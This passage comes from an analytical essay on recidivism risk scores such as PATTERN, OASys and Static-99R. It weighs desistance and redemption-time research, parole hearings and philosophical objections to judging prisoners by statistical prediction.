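A bigger problem with using these results to defend the tool is that nobody in the data took a course in order to lower a PATTERN score. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, after everyone in the review had left prison, and the researchers calculated the scores later from old records. A man who finishes four courses when they do nothing for his score is probably more motivated than average. Once courses bring release closer, people with no intention of changing also have a reason to sign up, and the same nine points may mean less. The next review was due to cover the first people staff scored before release, but in January 2026 GAO still named the 2024 review as the most recent.

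The tool's scores also correspond to different recidivism rates by race. At the same general score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to recidivate than White men, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The gap has grown in successive reviews for both Black men and Black women. The prison service is trying to assemble data on reconvictions, and using them might reduce the problem if some of it comes from counting arrests.

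### Can prisoners get the courses?

A score that can fall is only useful to people who can do the things that lower it. Under the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), only designated programs count toward the score. According to GAO, these are 10 of the 48 programs that the Bureau classes as reducing recidivism, plus one of 73 other activities. By September 2025, the Bureau had finished evaluating only two of the 48. Adult continuing education counts because it correlates with lower recidivism, although the Bureau does not class it as reducing recidivism. The people who take it may be those who would have done well anyway.

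GAO also reviewed 16 prisoners' files and found that 10 had spent more than two years on a waiting list for at least one program. Staff blamed lockdowns and shortages of teachers and space. Of about 140,000 people in federal prison in March 2024, more than 23% had completed no program or activity from 2022 to 2024.

Access may also be uneven between groups. In the 2024 review, 64% of Native American men had completed none of the courses that count, compared with 44% of White men. Native American men's average general score fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 for White men. Shorter sentences might explain some of these differences.

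### Ratings that staff get wrong

Officers can rate temper or attitudes carelessly, and people under supervision can learn what officers want to hear. Some case files behind the OASys study showed no change across a large number of items, which suggests that officers were copying old answers forward. Howard and Dixon can reply that changes in the ratings still predicted violence, even though the ratings came from ordinary officers doing their normal work. Random mistakes would usually make such a link look weaker than it is.

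The study is much less reassuring about deliberate faking, because these people, like the Texas parolees, were already in the community and had less to gain from faking than a prisoner hoping for release.

PATTERN relies on records such as completed courses and findings of misconduct instead of attitude ratings. Records are harder to fake, although a prisoner can complete a course without learning anything. They can also be wrong. GAO found that completion records were generally accurate, but one file showed a prisoner starting and finishing a program in a single day when it normally takes six to nine months.

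### Poverty as a risk factor

The OASys score can include ten points for poor employability and accommodation, as many as for the worst drinking problem. In the study, 59% of people had no full-time job and 17% had no settled home. A man who loses his home because his landlord sells the building can be scored as a higher risk, even though he has done nothing wrong.

Housing does predict violence. Accommodation has only 10% of the changeable points, but Howard and Dixon calculated that it accounted for 24% of the changes in the likelihood of violent reoffending. Leaving it out would make the score less accurate, but keeping it means that a person may face closer supervision because he is poor, when he needs somewhere to live. Barabas and colleagues would use facts like this to decide what help to offer, rather than to predict reoffending.

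The evidence on work is weaker. Initial employability ratings predicted violence better than later changes in those ratings did, and the researchers suspect that the item partly reflects a more lasting trait. If so, when a man finds a job, his risk score may fall more than his risk does.

PATTERN does not include housing or employment before prison, so being poor does not directly raise a prisoner's score. The federal prison service records work and money problems in a separate needs assessment, SPARC-13, and GAO found that these were the two most common needs among prisoners at the end of 2024. Getting help with either one lowers a prisoner's PATTERN score only if the help comes through one of the programs that PATTERN counts.

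## The case for letting old offenses count for less

People who want old offenses to count for less base their case on how long a person has gone without a new one. That evidence requires no interview, course or officer's rating, and everyone who leaves prison can build it up. Some of the research behind this view is about why people stop offending, and the rest is about how many do.

### Why people stop

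Offending peaks in the late teens and early twenties and then falls steeply, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. *Desistance-Focused Criminal Justice Practice* (Bucklen, 2021) mentions, as one possible reason, that the part of the brain that restrains impulses may not mature until the mid to late twenties. Whatever the cause, many people stop offending as they get older, so a conviction at 19 is much weaker evidence that a man will offend at 45 than that he will offend at 20.

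Age can't explain why one man of 30 stops offending and another carries on. John Laub and Robert Sampson, who study crime over whole lives, point to "turning points" such as marriage and steady work. According to Bucklen, they think the turning points that lead people out of crime cut them off from their past, give them support and supervision, and change their daily routine and how they see themselves. On this view, a man's circumstances change before his outlook does, and he may stop offending simply because he now spends his evenings at home, even if his outlook never changes.

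Others think a person's outlook changes first. Maruna is known for the idea that people who stop offending come to tell a different story about who they are. *Desistance from Crime over the Life Course* (Lattimore, Dawes and Barrick, 2018) describes a similar theory by Raymond Paternoster and Shawn Bushway, in which a man keeps his criminal identity until it does him more harm than good. He starts to see his failures as connected, fears where they are leading (dying in prison, for example), and only then looks for a job or a wife.

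Lattimore and colleagues followed 479 people who had left prison or juvenile detention in South Carolina about a decade earlier, and interviewed 208 of them. Those who explained why they stayed out of crime often mentioned their children, the experience of prison, religion, work, sobriety, or a change in how they thought about crime. These answers fit both kinds of theory, though people may prefer to credit their own decision over luck in finding steady work. Stopping was rare in this group. By the end of 2015, 90% had been arrested again, and the average was about seven new arrests.

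A database can record age exactly. It could also record marriages and payroll jobs, but not whether a marriage keeps a man at home or whether he cares about the job. It can't record a change in how someone sees himself, and the documents people offer as a substitute may not help much. *Criminal Records, Positive Credentials and Recidivism* studied people who were denied clearance to work after a background check and asked for reconsideration, with evidence that they had reformed. Employer recommendations and completed programs were associated with being cleared to work, but none of the evidence predicted less reoffending. Everyone in the sample had contested the denial, which may itself be a sign of lower risk, so the documents might predict reoffending better in a wider group.

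Whatever causes desistance, it appears in a criminal record only as a period with no new entries, so a designer can use that period without deciding which theory is right.

### The risk that remains

Time without a new offense matters because the hazard, the risk that remains for people who have not reoffended so far, falls as that time grows. Hanson estimates that 5% to 15% of men with a sexual offense on their record will be caught for another within five years of release. At the middle of that range, that is ten of every 100 men, and he expects about five more to be caught in years six to ten.

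| Point in time | Men still clean | Caught in the next five years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After five clean years | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |

The total number of men caught rises from 10 to 15, while the risk for a man who is still clean falls by almost half. People often confuse the two. "Fifteen percent reoffend within ten years" fairly describes the whole group on the day of release, but that figure is far too high for someone who has gone the first five years without reoffending, because most of the new offenses happened in that period.

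### First arrests in New York

In 2009, Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura tried to work out how old a criminal record has to be before an employer can reasonably ignore it. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used New York State's records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest came in 1980, which gave them 27 years to look for a second. For each year they calculated:

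hazard in year t = people with a new arrest in year t ÷ people with no new arrest before year t

A person with a new arrest in year three drops out of the calculation, so the hazard in year ten covers only people with no new arrest before then. Any new arrest counted except one for drunk driving or one within 30 days of the first, which might have concerned the same crime. The main results are for people who were 16, 18 or 20 at their first arrest.

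They then compared this hazard with the arrest rate among all New Yorkers of the same age. The comparison group aged along with the people in the study, so both groups lived through the late-1980s surge in violent crime. The hazard can fall below the general rate because the general population includes people with recent arrests. This is how many years the hazard took to fall to the general rate.

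| First arrest for | Age 16 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

At the crossing point, the chance of arrest in the next year was still around 10% in every group, so the general population is an easy standard for people in their twenties to meet. It is even easier here because the general rate is the number of arrests divided by the number of people, which counts a New Yorker with three arrests in a year three times. If the researchers had counted each arrested person only once, the general rate would have been lower and the crossing later.

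People who have never been arrested are a much harder standard to match. Blumstein and Nakamura had no records on them, so they estimated their number at each age by subtracting people with earlier first arrests from the state's population. The chance of a first arrest was below 3% a year even at 16. For people with a record, the yearly chance of a new arrest came close to the rate for people never arrested but stayed above it, even after 20 years without one.

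An employer therefore has to decide how close a person's risk must be to that of someone who has never been arrested. If he accepts a risk five percentage points higher, a person first arrested at 18 needs 4.8 clean years after a property crime and 8 after a violent one. That is more than double the risk for someone who has never been arrested, so a stricter employer would want a longer wait. He can't determine from the data how much risk he ought to accept.

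### Testing the result elsewhere

In 2006, Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway asked whether an old record still predicts crime. Bushway recalls in *The Accidental Expert* that they were answering an appeals court's question about whether the risk of people with a record ever falls to that of people without one. Their data covered a group of people born in Philadelphia, including those who never got into trouble, so they could compare people with and without records directly. They found that the risk of people with records moved toward that of people without. Such samples tend to be small, however, and few of the people in them have a record followed by many clean years. The work later informed federal guidance on how employers may use old convictions.

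Blumstein and Nakamura's larger study had a different weakness, because all the first arrests came from one state in one year. In *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times* (2012), they added people first arrested in New York in 1985 and 1990, and in Florida and Illinois in 1980. This time they asked how long it took for the chance of a new arrest to fall to 10% a year, and then to 3%. The ranges below are for people who were 19 or 20 at a first arrest that led to a conviction.

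| First offense | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 4 to 7 | 11 to 15 |
| Drugs | 4 | 10 to 14 |
| Property | 3 to 4 | 8 to 11 |

Rates differed considerably between states in the first few years and then became more similar. The type of the first crime also became less useful for predicting the type of the next one.

The gap in rearrest between Black and White people also narrowed with time. Uneven policing could still cause harm under a score that rewards time without an arrest, because one minor arrest could reset a person's count to zero.

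These studies followed people after a first adult arrest. The South Carolina group had long records, and nine in ten never came close to ten years without an arrest. A waiting period based on first arrests would probably be too short for people like them. Even so, among 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in the 1970s, only 3.3% of those who stayed out of trouble for ten years had a new conviction in the next ten, according to Blumstein and Nakamura.

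### Twenty years without a new sexual offense

Hanson and his colleagues asked the same question about people who commit sexual offenses, whom the public tends to see as a lifelong danger. In a 2014 study of 7,740 men, the risk of being caught for another sexual offense fell by about half for every five years a man went without reoffending. For the highest-risk men, it fell from about 7% a year to below 1% after ten years.

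In 2018 the researchers calculated how long men took to fall below a five-year risk of 2%, which is roughly the rate at which people with only non-sexual convictions commit a first sexual offense. Men with the lowest scores on Static-99R were already below 2% when they left prison. Men with average scores took about ten years, and those with scores well above average took more than 20.

The latest version of this work gives the risk from any point up to 20 years after release. These are three of the 14 possible scores.

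| Clean years since release | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 17.1% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The man who left prison at 42 with a score of 4 will always have that score, because it describes him on the day of release, but the risk it implies falls the longer he goes without reoffending. Hanson puts the lifetime risk for men in general at just under 2%, and this man would reach that level after 14 clean years, at 56. By the same standard, about 3% of men with a sexual offense on their record would be no riskier than other men at release, and 57% would be after ten clean years.

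The table exaggerates how fast the risk disappears near the end. The researchers set the risk to zero after year 20, so the figure for year 15 covers only the next five years. They chose this cutoff because only one of the 394 men they could follow from year 20 to year 25 was caught for a new sexual offense. With only one case, the true rate could be several times higher, but it would still be very low, so the cutoff seems reasonable. Hanson gave these figures as a paid expert in a challenge to Michigan's registry, but the studies behind them appeared in academic journals, and the general result isn't much disputed. He quotes Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame, who call the decline of risk over time "among the best replicated results in empirical criminology".

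### Starting the estimate again

Most scores estimate a person's risk as of the day of sentencing or release, but a landlord or employer may look at the same record ten years later. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "reset principle", under which a model must estimate the person's risk as of the day of the background check.

Suppose a man with five convictions, the last at 25, applies for a job at 38. An ordinary tool compares him with everyone who had a record like his at 25, while a tool that follows the reset principle compares him with only those who then went 13 years without another conviction.

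Bushway and colleagues built a model of this type with conviction records for more than a million people in North Carolina. Most people with a conviction never had another. Those with the longest records started at a much higher risk, but after enough years without a new conviction, their risk was similar to that of people who had started at the lowest. The model's predictions also matched reconviction rates well. The researchers recommend using at least ten years of data and counting convictions instead of arrests. In the full report, *Providing Another Chance*, they warn that such a model may still reproduce the biases of the courts and police that supplied the data.

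RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024), a brief for employers, calls the time since a person's last conviction the most reliable single predictor of reoffending, followed by age and the number of convictions. *Safe to Hire* (Chase, Bushway and colleagues, 2026) examines whether statistical models could judge job candidates with records more accurately and fairly than employers, whose decisions are often inconsistent. Designers could also keep an existing tool and add a formula that reduces the points for old offenses.

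### Do people change, or do the risky ones drop out?

A falling hazard of rearrest doesn't prove that people reform, because it could appear even if nobody did. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison. Each year for the rest of their lives, 300 of them have a 30% chance of a new arrest and the other 700 have a 3% chance.

| Year | Riskier people still clean | Safer people still clean | New arrests that year | Hazard |
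|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 111 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 50 | 601 | 33 | 5.1% |
| 11 | 8 | 516 | 18 | 3.4% |

The hazard falls by more than two thirds although each person's risk stays the same. The riskier people get arrested and leave the group, so after ten years almost everyone left was safe from the start. Criminologists call this population heterogeneity, but "sorting" is a simpler name. A thousand identical people who all gradually gave up crime could produce the same last column, so nobody can tell sorting from change from the curve alone.

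People with a strong tendency to offend are probably rearrested quickly, and staying clean then probably strengthens the commitment of those who remain. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest both effects but did not test them.

The best evidence that people change comes from studies of what happens when their circumstances improve. *A New Look at the Employment and Recidivism Relationship* (Denver, Siwach and Bushway, 2017) estimated how clearance to work affected later arrests among 6,648 people with criminal records who had provisional offers for health-care jobs in New York. *Evaluating the Impact of "Old" Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines* summarizes the result as a reduction in recidivism for some of them. Clearance would have had no effect if recidivism depended only on how likely people already were to reoffend.

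Sorting could still account for much of the decline. In Hanson's study, men in the highest-risk group who went ten years without a new offense had a yearly risk below 1%. If none of them had changed, they must already have been low-risk when they left prison, even though the tool had rated them high-risk. This is quite possible, because only about a quarter of men with a score of 6 are caught for a new sexual offense within ten years.

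The explanation doesn't matter to someone who only needs an estimate. In the invented example, an employer should expect an applicant with ten clean years to have a 3.4% chance of arrest in the next year, whether the applicant was always safe or used to be dangerous and has reformed.

The explanation affects what to do in the meantime. If the explanation is all sorting, a prison can't lower anyone's risk by helping him find work, and the best investment would be a better test at release, which could spare the 700 safer people years of suspicion. If people do change, partly because of jobs, then an employer who demands ten clean years before hiring anyone may be withholding something that helps produce them. Real change can also reverse. A man who stays out of trouble because of his marriage may be at greater risk after a divorce, so his clean years would be less of a guarantee than those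 of someone who was never likely to offend.

### What the curve leaves out

Some people appear to have stopped offending because they can't offend or because nobody would know if they did. A man who dies in year three counts as arrest-free in every later year unless researchers learn of his death. A man in prison can't be arrested on the street, and a man who moves from New York to New Jersey may be arrested there without New York ever recording it. Blumstein and Nakamura cite two estimates of the share of released prisoners who are arrested in another state, 7.6% and about 10%. In their own data, only about 10% of people with a first arrest for robbery went to prison, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

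Errors of this size would not create the decline. If a tenth of the people on the list after ten years had died or moved away, a measured hazard of 3% would mean a true hazard of about 3.3%. These errors could matter more in long studies of older men, since the man released at 42 would be 62 by year 20, when deaths are more common.

Undetected crime is a bigger problem. In *Why "Rehabilitating" Repeat Criminal Offenders Often Fails*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Logan, Wright and Meyers (2025) point out that most crimes don't lead to an arrest. Hanson replies that the groups he compares these men with also commit undetected crimes. He thinks police are more likely to catch a man they already know, which would make the comparison too harsh on men with a record.

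His reply supports the claim that a man with many clean years is no riskier than other men. It gives weaker support to the absolute percentages, which are certainly too low, and it would fail if people who have been through the courts once become better at avoiding a second arrest. Surveys that ask people about their own offending could help, although Bucklen notes that people may not answer accurately. He thinks researchers should ideally use both surveys and arrest records.

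### Clean compared with whom?

Some of the strongest criticism of waiting periods comes from researchers who helped develop them. In *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (2017), DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues argue that policies put too much weight on the time since the last offense. They imagine two applicants who have each gone ten years without an arrest after a single conviction. One was convicted at 20 and is now 30, and the other was convicted at 30 and is now 40.

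The usual method compares each applicant with people of the same age who have no record. Because arrests decline with age, a 40-year-old has to meet a stricter standard than a 30-year-old, and it's hard to see why an employer would want that. The employer may also hire 25-year-olds with no record, who are more likely to be arrested than 30-year-olds with no record. The employer could therefore reject an applicant with an old conviction and hire someone more likely to be arrested.

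DeWitt and colleagues studied 139,697 people who had got entry-level jobs in long-term health care and needed to pass a background check. They found that many employees with no record would have failed the standards that researchers had proposed for people with one. They recommend holding everyone to a single maximum level of risk, set so that most people without a record fall below it. This would clear a sizable minority of people with records without raising the risk employers already accept.

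This is an objection to fixed waiting periods. The risk of reoffending still falls the longer a person goes without a new offense. A tool that estimates each applicant's current risk, as the reset principle requires, could use that time along with age and the number of convictions. It would need a single cutoff, and someone would have to justify it.

### If programs rarely work

Logan and colleagues are skeptical that prisons can reform people. They report that treatment lowers recidivism by about 10% on average, which would cut a 50% rearrest rate to about 45%. They also cite a review of 29 randomized trials, covering 9,443 people, in which the overall benefit disappeared once the reviewers left out trials with fewer than 50 participants.

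Their main example is Washington State, which in the late 1990s required its juvenile courts to use programs that had done well in earlier studies. The first evaluation reported that family therapy had cut felony reoffending by 38%, but that figure covered only therapists whom staff had rated competent. Among everyone who received the therapy, 24.2% committed a new felony within 18 months, compared with 27% of the control group, and chance could explain the difference. A 2023 evaluation found that young people in the program reoffended more than those on the waiting list.

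These results are a serious problem for a score that gives points for finishing courses. They are much less of a problem for one that counts clean years, because it gives credit only after a person has stayed out of trouble, whether the reason was a course, a marriage or a religious conversion.

Logan and colleagues also write that nobody can predict who will stop offending, or when. If they are right, that is a reason to wait and see. But most people with a conviction in North Carolina never had another, so they overstate the case when they say that the people who commit crimes today will continue until age, illness, prison or death stops them. Their claim is closer to the truth for the repeat offenders they are writing about, and it fits the South Carolina group better. For people like that, a rule based on clean years would be accurate but would help only the few who get through the first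 years.

### No clean years in prison

Offense-free time counts only time in the community, so a prisoner has none. The RAND researchers built their model for people who are not currently incarcerated, and Hanson's table starts on the day of release, so neither can show which prisoners have changed.

Risk assessments should distinguish the age of an offense from the time a person has spent free without a new arrest. Suppose two men commit the same robbery at 20. One receives probation and has no new arrest by 30, while the other spends those ten years in prison. A rule that ignores offenses at least ten years old would treat them alike, even though only the first has shown that he can live outside prison for ten years without being arrested.

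The man in prison has grown older, and a score can fairly reflect this. A parole board can also consider how long he has gone without a misconduct report, a factor PATTERN uses. But a prison controls where he sleeps, whom he meets and what he can buy, so five years without trouble there are probably weaker evidence than five years without trouble outside. The redemption studies can't show how much weaker, because they measured only what people did in the community.

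Louisiana officials cancelled a parole hearing for Calvin Alexander, who was 70. However much he had changed, he could not have earned a single clean year by this measure without first being released for other reasons.

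## The case against asking a score to recognize reform

A prisoner can't build up clean years in the community, so the traditional way for him to show that he has changed is to explain himself to a parole board. Some people think no score can replace this, because reform is partly a matter of a man's reasons, remorse and commitments, which risk tables don't include. Others who doubt that scores can recognize reform think courts and prisons should spend less effort predicting who will reoffend and more finding out what would prevent it.

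### What a hearing is for

The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) concerned three men whom the board had refused an in-person hearing. Officials had recalled one of them, Michael Osborn, to prison on the day of his release. He had reached his hostel 20 minutes late, and his supervisor had heard that he replied "not for another two hours" when reminded that he couldn't have firearms. On paper that could be a threat or a bad joke, and a panel that questions him has some chance of telling which.

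Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment, held that fairness will often require a hearing when risk depends on qualities that the board can best judge by seeing or questioning the prisoner. He expected this to be true of many people who have spent years in custody. Apart from accuracy, he also held that people whose rights are at stake should be able to take part in the decision if they have something relevant to say, because they are "beings capable of explaining themselves", a phrase he quoted from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. An old English case gives the example of Adam, whom God heard before passing sentence although God already knew what he had done. On this view, even a perfectly accurate score could not replace a hearing.

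In *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board* (2025), the High Court considered whether fairness can require a hearing purely so that a prisoner with no realistic prospect of release can take part.

Hearings can take scores into account. At the time of Osborn's case, government directions told the board to consider a life prisoner's efforts to change the attitudes behind his crime, his conduct in prison, his mental health and the result of any validated risk tool. The board had no formula for combining these. This approach is close to structured professional judgment, and it treats the score as one piece of evidence that the prisoner can respond to.

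### What prisoners say about parole

Prisoners do not always describe the kind of hearing Lord Reed had in mind. *Being assessed, being processed* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 men serving life for murder in two English prisons, who had served an average of 17 years. Many said their character had changed. Jeff had discovered that he could be kind to people. Grant held the same beliefs as before but was less willing to force them on others. Such changes may be real and important, but they are hard to express in terms of risk.

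Frank, who had a history of opiate abuse, said his panel spent perhaps half an hour on his codeine prescription, longer than it spent on his crime. He recalled the board telling him "we don't focus on the positives, because they're a given". It was fair to ask about the codeine, but a panel that asks only about such things covers much the same items as a risk tool and gives the prisoner little chance to show what the tool leaves out.

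The men also knew what was at stake. Taylor reckoned that 90% of the prisoners there told parole boards what they wanted to hear. Ian said he was innocent of murder but accepted responsibility for managing the risks described in his file. Chris, facing a seventh or eighth refusal, grew tired of being asked what he would do if he met his co-defendant. He finally said he would kill him, because he thought the panel wanted that answer. *Imposed stories* (Hall and Rossmanith, 2016) reports a similar pattern in Australia, where the stories offenders tell about themselves often have little to do with their own reflections because the justice system supplies the story.

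Remorse is an especially poor test for people who were wrongly convicted. Smith (2026), in *Can Claims of Innocence be a Pathway to Parole?*, describes Andrew Malkinson, whom an English court sentenced to life in prison for rape in 2004. His minimum term was seven years, but he spent another decade in prison, denying the crime throughout. DNA evidence later showed that another man had committed it.

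These are mostly prisoners' accounts, and the panels might describe the same hearings differently. How well people judge reform compared with formulas is a separate question. But a hearing clearly gives a board only a man's own account of his reasons, at a time when he has a strong incentive to say what the board wants to hear.

### The person in the file

A parole panel reads a prisoner's file before it meets him. Bradley Read, a former senior prison manager who now studies parole, told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that these files can run to 450 pages and that prisoners have no say in what goes into them. All 15 serving prisoners he interviewed said they didn't recognize the person in the file. He also found that many board members paid more attention to the criminal history in the file than to who the prisoner was now. More than 90% of hearings are now online, which Read thinks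 adds to the distance between panel and prisoner.

Read returns to the subject in the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), exploring how the files can shape a prisoner's identity and weaken his sense of agency. In *‘Always gotta be two mans’*, Warr (2020) uses the term "narrative labour" in writing about life-sentenced prisoners, who have to deal with an identity that the prison has imposed on them. Similarly, the people on parole whom Werth (2024) interviewed for *‘That's not who I am’* felt that the parole agency fundamentally misjudged who they were.

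Maruna and others think people stop offending partly by coming to see themselves differently. If so, a file that keeps repeating an old account of someone could make that change harder. This is plausible, but 15 interviews with men still in prison can't show whether it leads to more crime. The complaint is also about files that people write, so a prison could abolish every score and still describe a man in terms he doesn't recognize. Read proposes shorter files, more openness about the process and more say for prisoners over what the files contain.

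### The argument from agency

Several philosophers think the trouble with a score goes deeper than the facts it omits. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, discusses versions of this view by Ronald Dworkin, Antony Duff and Alec Walen. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. The state must treat a person as an agent, meaning someone who decides what to do in the light of his own values.
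2. To treat a person as an agent is to judge him by what he has done, not by what other people like him have done.
3. A risk score judges a person by what other people like him have done.
4. So the state must not keep a person in prison because of a risk score.

The third premise is roughly right. A man's own convictions put him in a band, but other people's arrests supply the percentage.

An estimated 30% chance of a new arrest doesn't seem to deny that a person can choose. Of 100 people with that estimate, about 70 will have no new arrest, and nobody is claiming that the other 30 had no choice. We can be almost certain that an honest friend will repay a loan and still think she is able to keep the money. Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024), in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, describe the odds of reoffending as the person's own "to beat". Some philosophers think that regarding someone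 as predictable treats him as a thing, but that would make it disrespectful to trust anyone because of their past behavior.

Jorgensen thinks the more serious problem is what the state does with the estimate. She argues that harming someone is reckless if one more fact could easily overturn the evidence for doing so, and that statistics alone are evidence of this kind. In the invented five-item table, finding work and giving up alcohol lowered a man's estimate from 65% to 40%. A board that held him on the first figure without checking would be relying on a number that two facts could overturn. This is a good reason to look for signs of reform before refusing release, but it supports rescoring him just as much as hearing him.

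The argument also has a gap in parole cases. Duff says the state may not call a person dangerous until his own criminal conduct has shown it, but everyone before a parole board has already been convicted. Jorgensen points out that the presumption of innocence can't explain what would be wrong with using scores after conviction. In *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025), Sabera fills the gap with Benjamin Eidelson's idea that treating people as individuals means recognizing both that their past choices were their own and that they can still reflect on their desires and control them. A man who has been violent still has that ability, and Sabera concludes that no prediction should add to anyone's punishment.

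This argument is convincing for sentencing. Castro and colleagues describe the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The lawyers had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw a forecast of Zilly's risk, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison, adding a year because of something Zilly might do later.

The argument is less clear for parole, because a man refused release in year four of a ten-year sentence is still serving the punishment a court thought he deserved for his crime. It is much stronger for English life prisoners who have passed their minimum term. The board can release such a man only if it is satisfied that holding him is no longer necessary to protect the public, so he stays in prison because of what he might do. Fred, one of the 26 men interviewed, was 15 years past his minimum term and waiting for his seventh hearing.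 Lord Reed thought that the longer a man has been held this way, the harder the board should look at whether his risk is unacceptable.

A hearing is also open to the objection in the third premise. A board member who believes a man's remorse is relying on experience with other men who seemed remorseful. If it is wrong to judge a man by others like him, it is still wrong when a person does it from memory. A hearing does give the prisoner a chance to answer, so the argument from agency is a good case for letting prisoners speak but a weak case for banning scores.

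### Predicting and changing

Barabas and colleagues think that arguments over how accurate or biased the tools are tend to overlook what the tools are for. Predicting how many people like a given man will be arrested again is different from finding out whether a particular change would cause fewer of them to be arrested. Regression, the statistical method behind most tools, selects and weights facts by how well they predict, so it is suited to prediction. Agencies then use the same facts to choose treatment, which depends on knowing what would reduce arrests.

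A trait can predict arrest without causing it at all. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Seth Prins and Adam Reich, in which heavy policing causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. The following illustration applies the example to 200 men on parole, using invented numbers.

| Where the men live | Resent the police | Don't resent the police | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
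| 100 in heavily policed areas | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 elsewhere | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Within each area, resentment makes no difference to the chance of arrest. But 44 of the 100 men who resent the police are arrested again (40 in the heavily policed areas and four elsewhere), compared with 26 of the 100 who don't. A designer who doesn't know where the men live will find that resentment predicts rearrest quite well and may add it to the tool as an "antisocial attitude". Suppose the prison then runs a course that removes all resentment. Half of the men in the heavily policed areas and a fifth of the others are still arrested, 70 men in total, the same as before. Policing all 200 men as lightly as those outside the heavily policed areas would have cut the number to 40, even if they committed just as many crimes.

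A factor can also contribute to reoffending without helping to predict it. If 98 of every 100 people leave prison without money, lacking money does little to distinguish those who will reoffend from those who won't, so a regression will give it almost no weight. Giving everyone some money might still lower reoffending a great deal. Prins and Reich argue that researchers confuse the causes of crime with the causes of differences between individuals.

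Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to suggest possible causes and then test them, ideally by randomly assigning people to receive a program or not. Where that isn't possible, researchers can compare people who received it with similar people who didn't. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey finding that only 16% of evaluations of American criminal justice programs were randomized, and they contrast this with medicine, where regulators require trials before a new drug reaches patients.

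They are right about how prisons should choose programs. A list of predictors is a bad guide to treatment, and Howard and Dixon's tests for a causal factor are an improvement but fall short of an experiment. But trials don't show who has reformed. Suppose a course cuts rearrest from 50% to 45%. Five men in every 100 avoided rearrest because of it, and nobody can say which five. Critics make the same objection to risk scores, that a result for a group doesn't show what is true of each member.

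### When a need becomes a reason for control

The criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat, whose work Barabas and colleagues draw on, objects that assessments that include needs, though meant to be more humane, strip those needs of their social context and present them as bad choices or psychological defects that "re-education" can fix. For example, a man who can't find a room in a city without cheap housing is described as having an accommodation problem. When that problem raises his score on a tool such as OASys, his need for housing becomes a reason to control him.

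Courses can work the same way. When the Parole Board reviewed Daniel Brockie's case, it kept him in prison partly because he had not completed work on domestic abuse. His lawyers replied that he couldn't meet the targets set for him in the prison where he was held. The board had other grounds, since he had absconded nine days after his release and stayed away for 26 months. But for a prisoner without that history, an unmet need and a course that is full or unavailable could be enough to keep him in prison.

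Leaving needs out of the assessment altogether would make it harder to offer help. A prison can record needs separately from the risk score, as American federal prisons do, but a parole board that reads both documents will still see them. Separate records help only if someone also decides which facts may count against a prisoner.

### What happens after release

A risk score can't include what happens to a person after staff calculate it. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, looked for the effect of this limit among 8,690 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had COMPAS scores. They compared Black and White defendants in the same risk category and followed them for up to 39 months after release.

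Among people rated low risk, Black defendants were rearrested more often, by as much as 6.5 percentage points. The difference became statistically significant after about nine months, though it may have begun earlier. It persisted when the researchers compared only people with identical scores. They found no such difference among people rated medium or high risk.

Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may be responsible, but had no data on any of these. Heavier policing could produce the same pattern. The score may also have missed differences that already existed on the day of release. The study is therefore better evidence that a low score can mean different things for different people than for any particular cause.

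If conditions after release explain the gap, treatment based on scores may miss the people it could help. The risk principle reserves the most intensive help for people with high scores, but the gap appeared among people with low scores. Han and colleagues cite a study in which encouraging people to use services after release reduced rearrest, most of all among Black participants. They don't propose giving everyone intensive programs, which can harm low-risk people. That concern doesn't apply in the same way to help with housing or work.

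### Someone still has to decide

None of this helps a parole board decide whether to release a particular man. The law in England requires the board to judge whether he still needs to be in prison to protect the public, which is a prediction even if nobody puts a number on it. Without a score, one member may be thinking of a 10% risk and another of 50%. A score's mistakes are on record, but when members don't write down their estimates, nobody can check later whether the people they thought were a 10% risk reoffended 10% of the time.

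Programs that target causes also need a way to choose among people when places are limited. Castro and colleagues, who think forecasts should never lengthen a sentence, still want to use them to decide who gets therapy and supervision.

Barabas and colleagues have a good answer, which is that release and detention are themselves interventions. A 65% risk is an estimate of what will happen if the board releases a man now, not of whether he would be safer to release after two more years in prison. Castro and colleagues cite a review by David Roodman, whose best estimate is that extra imprisonment in the United States has no net effect on crime, because the crimes people commit after they leave offset the crimes it prevents while they are inside. That is an average and may not hold for the most dangerous prisoners, but it means that a high score alone is a poor argument for delaying release.

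The state can also avoid the prediction by fixing release dates in advance. When the Supreme Court decided Osborn's case, English prisoners serving fixed terms of a year or more could generally leave halfway through without persuading anyone that they had reformed. This fits Sabera's view that punishment should depend only on the crime. It also means that a man who changes in the first year waits as long as one who never does. And officials still have to make predictions if they can recall people after release, as they did with Osborn.

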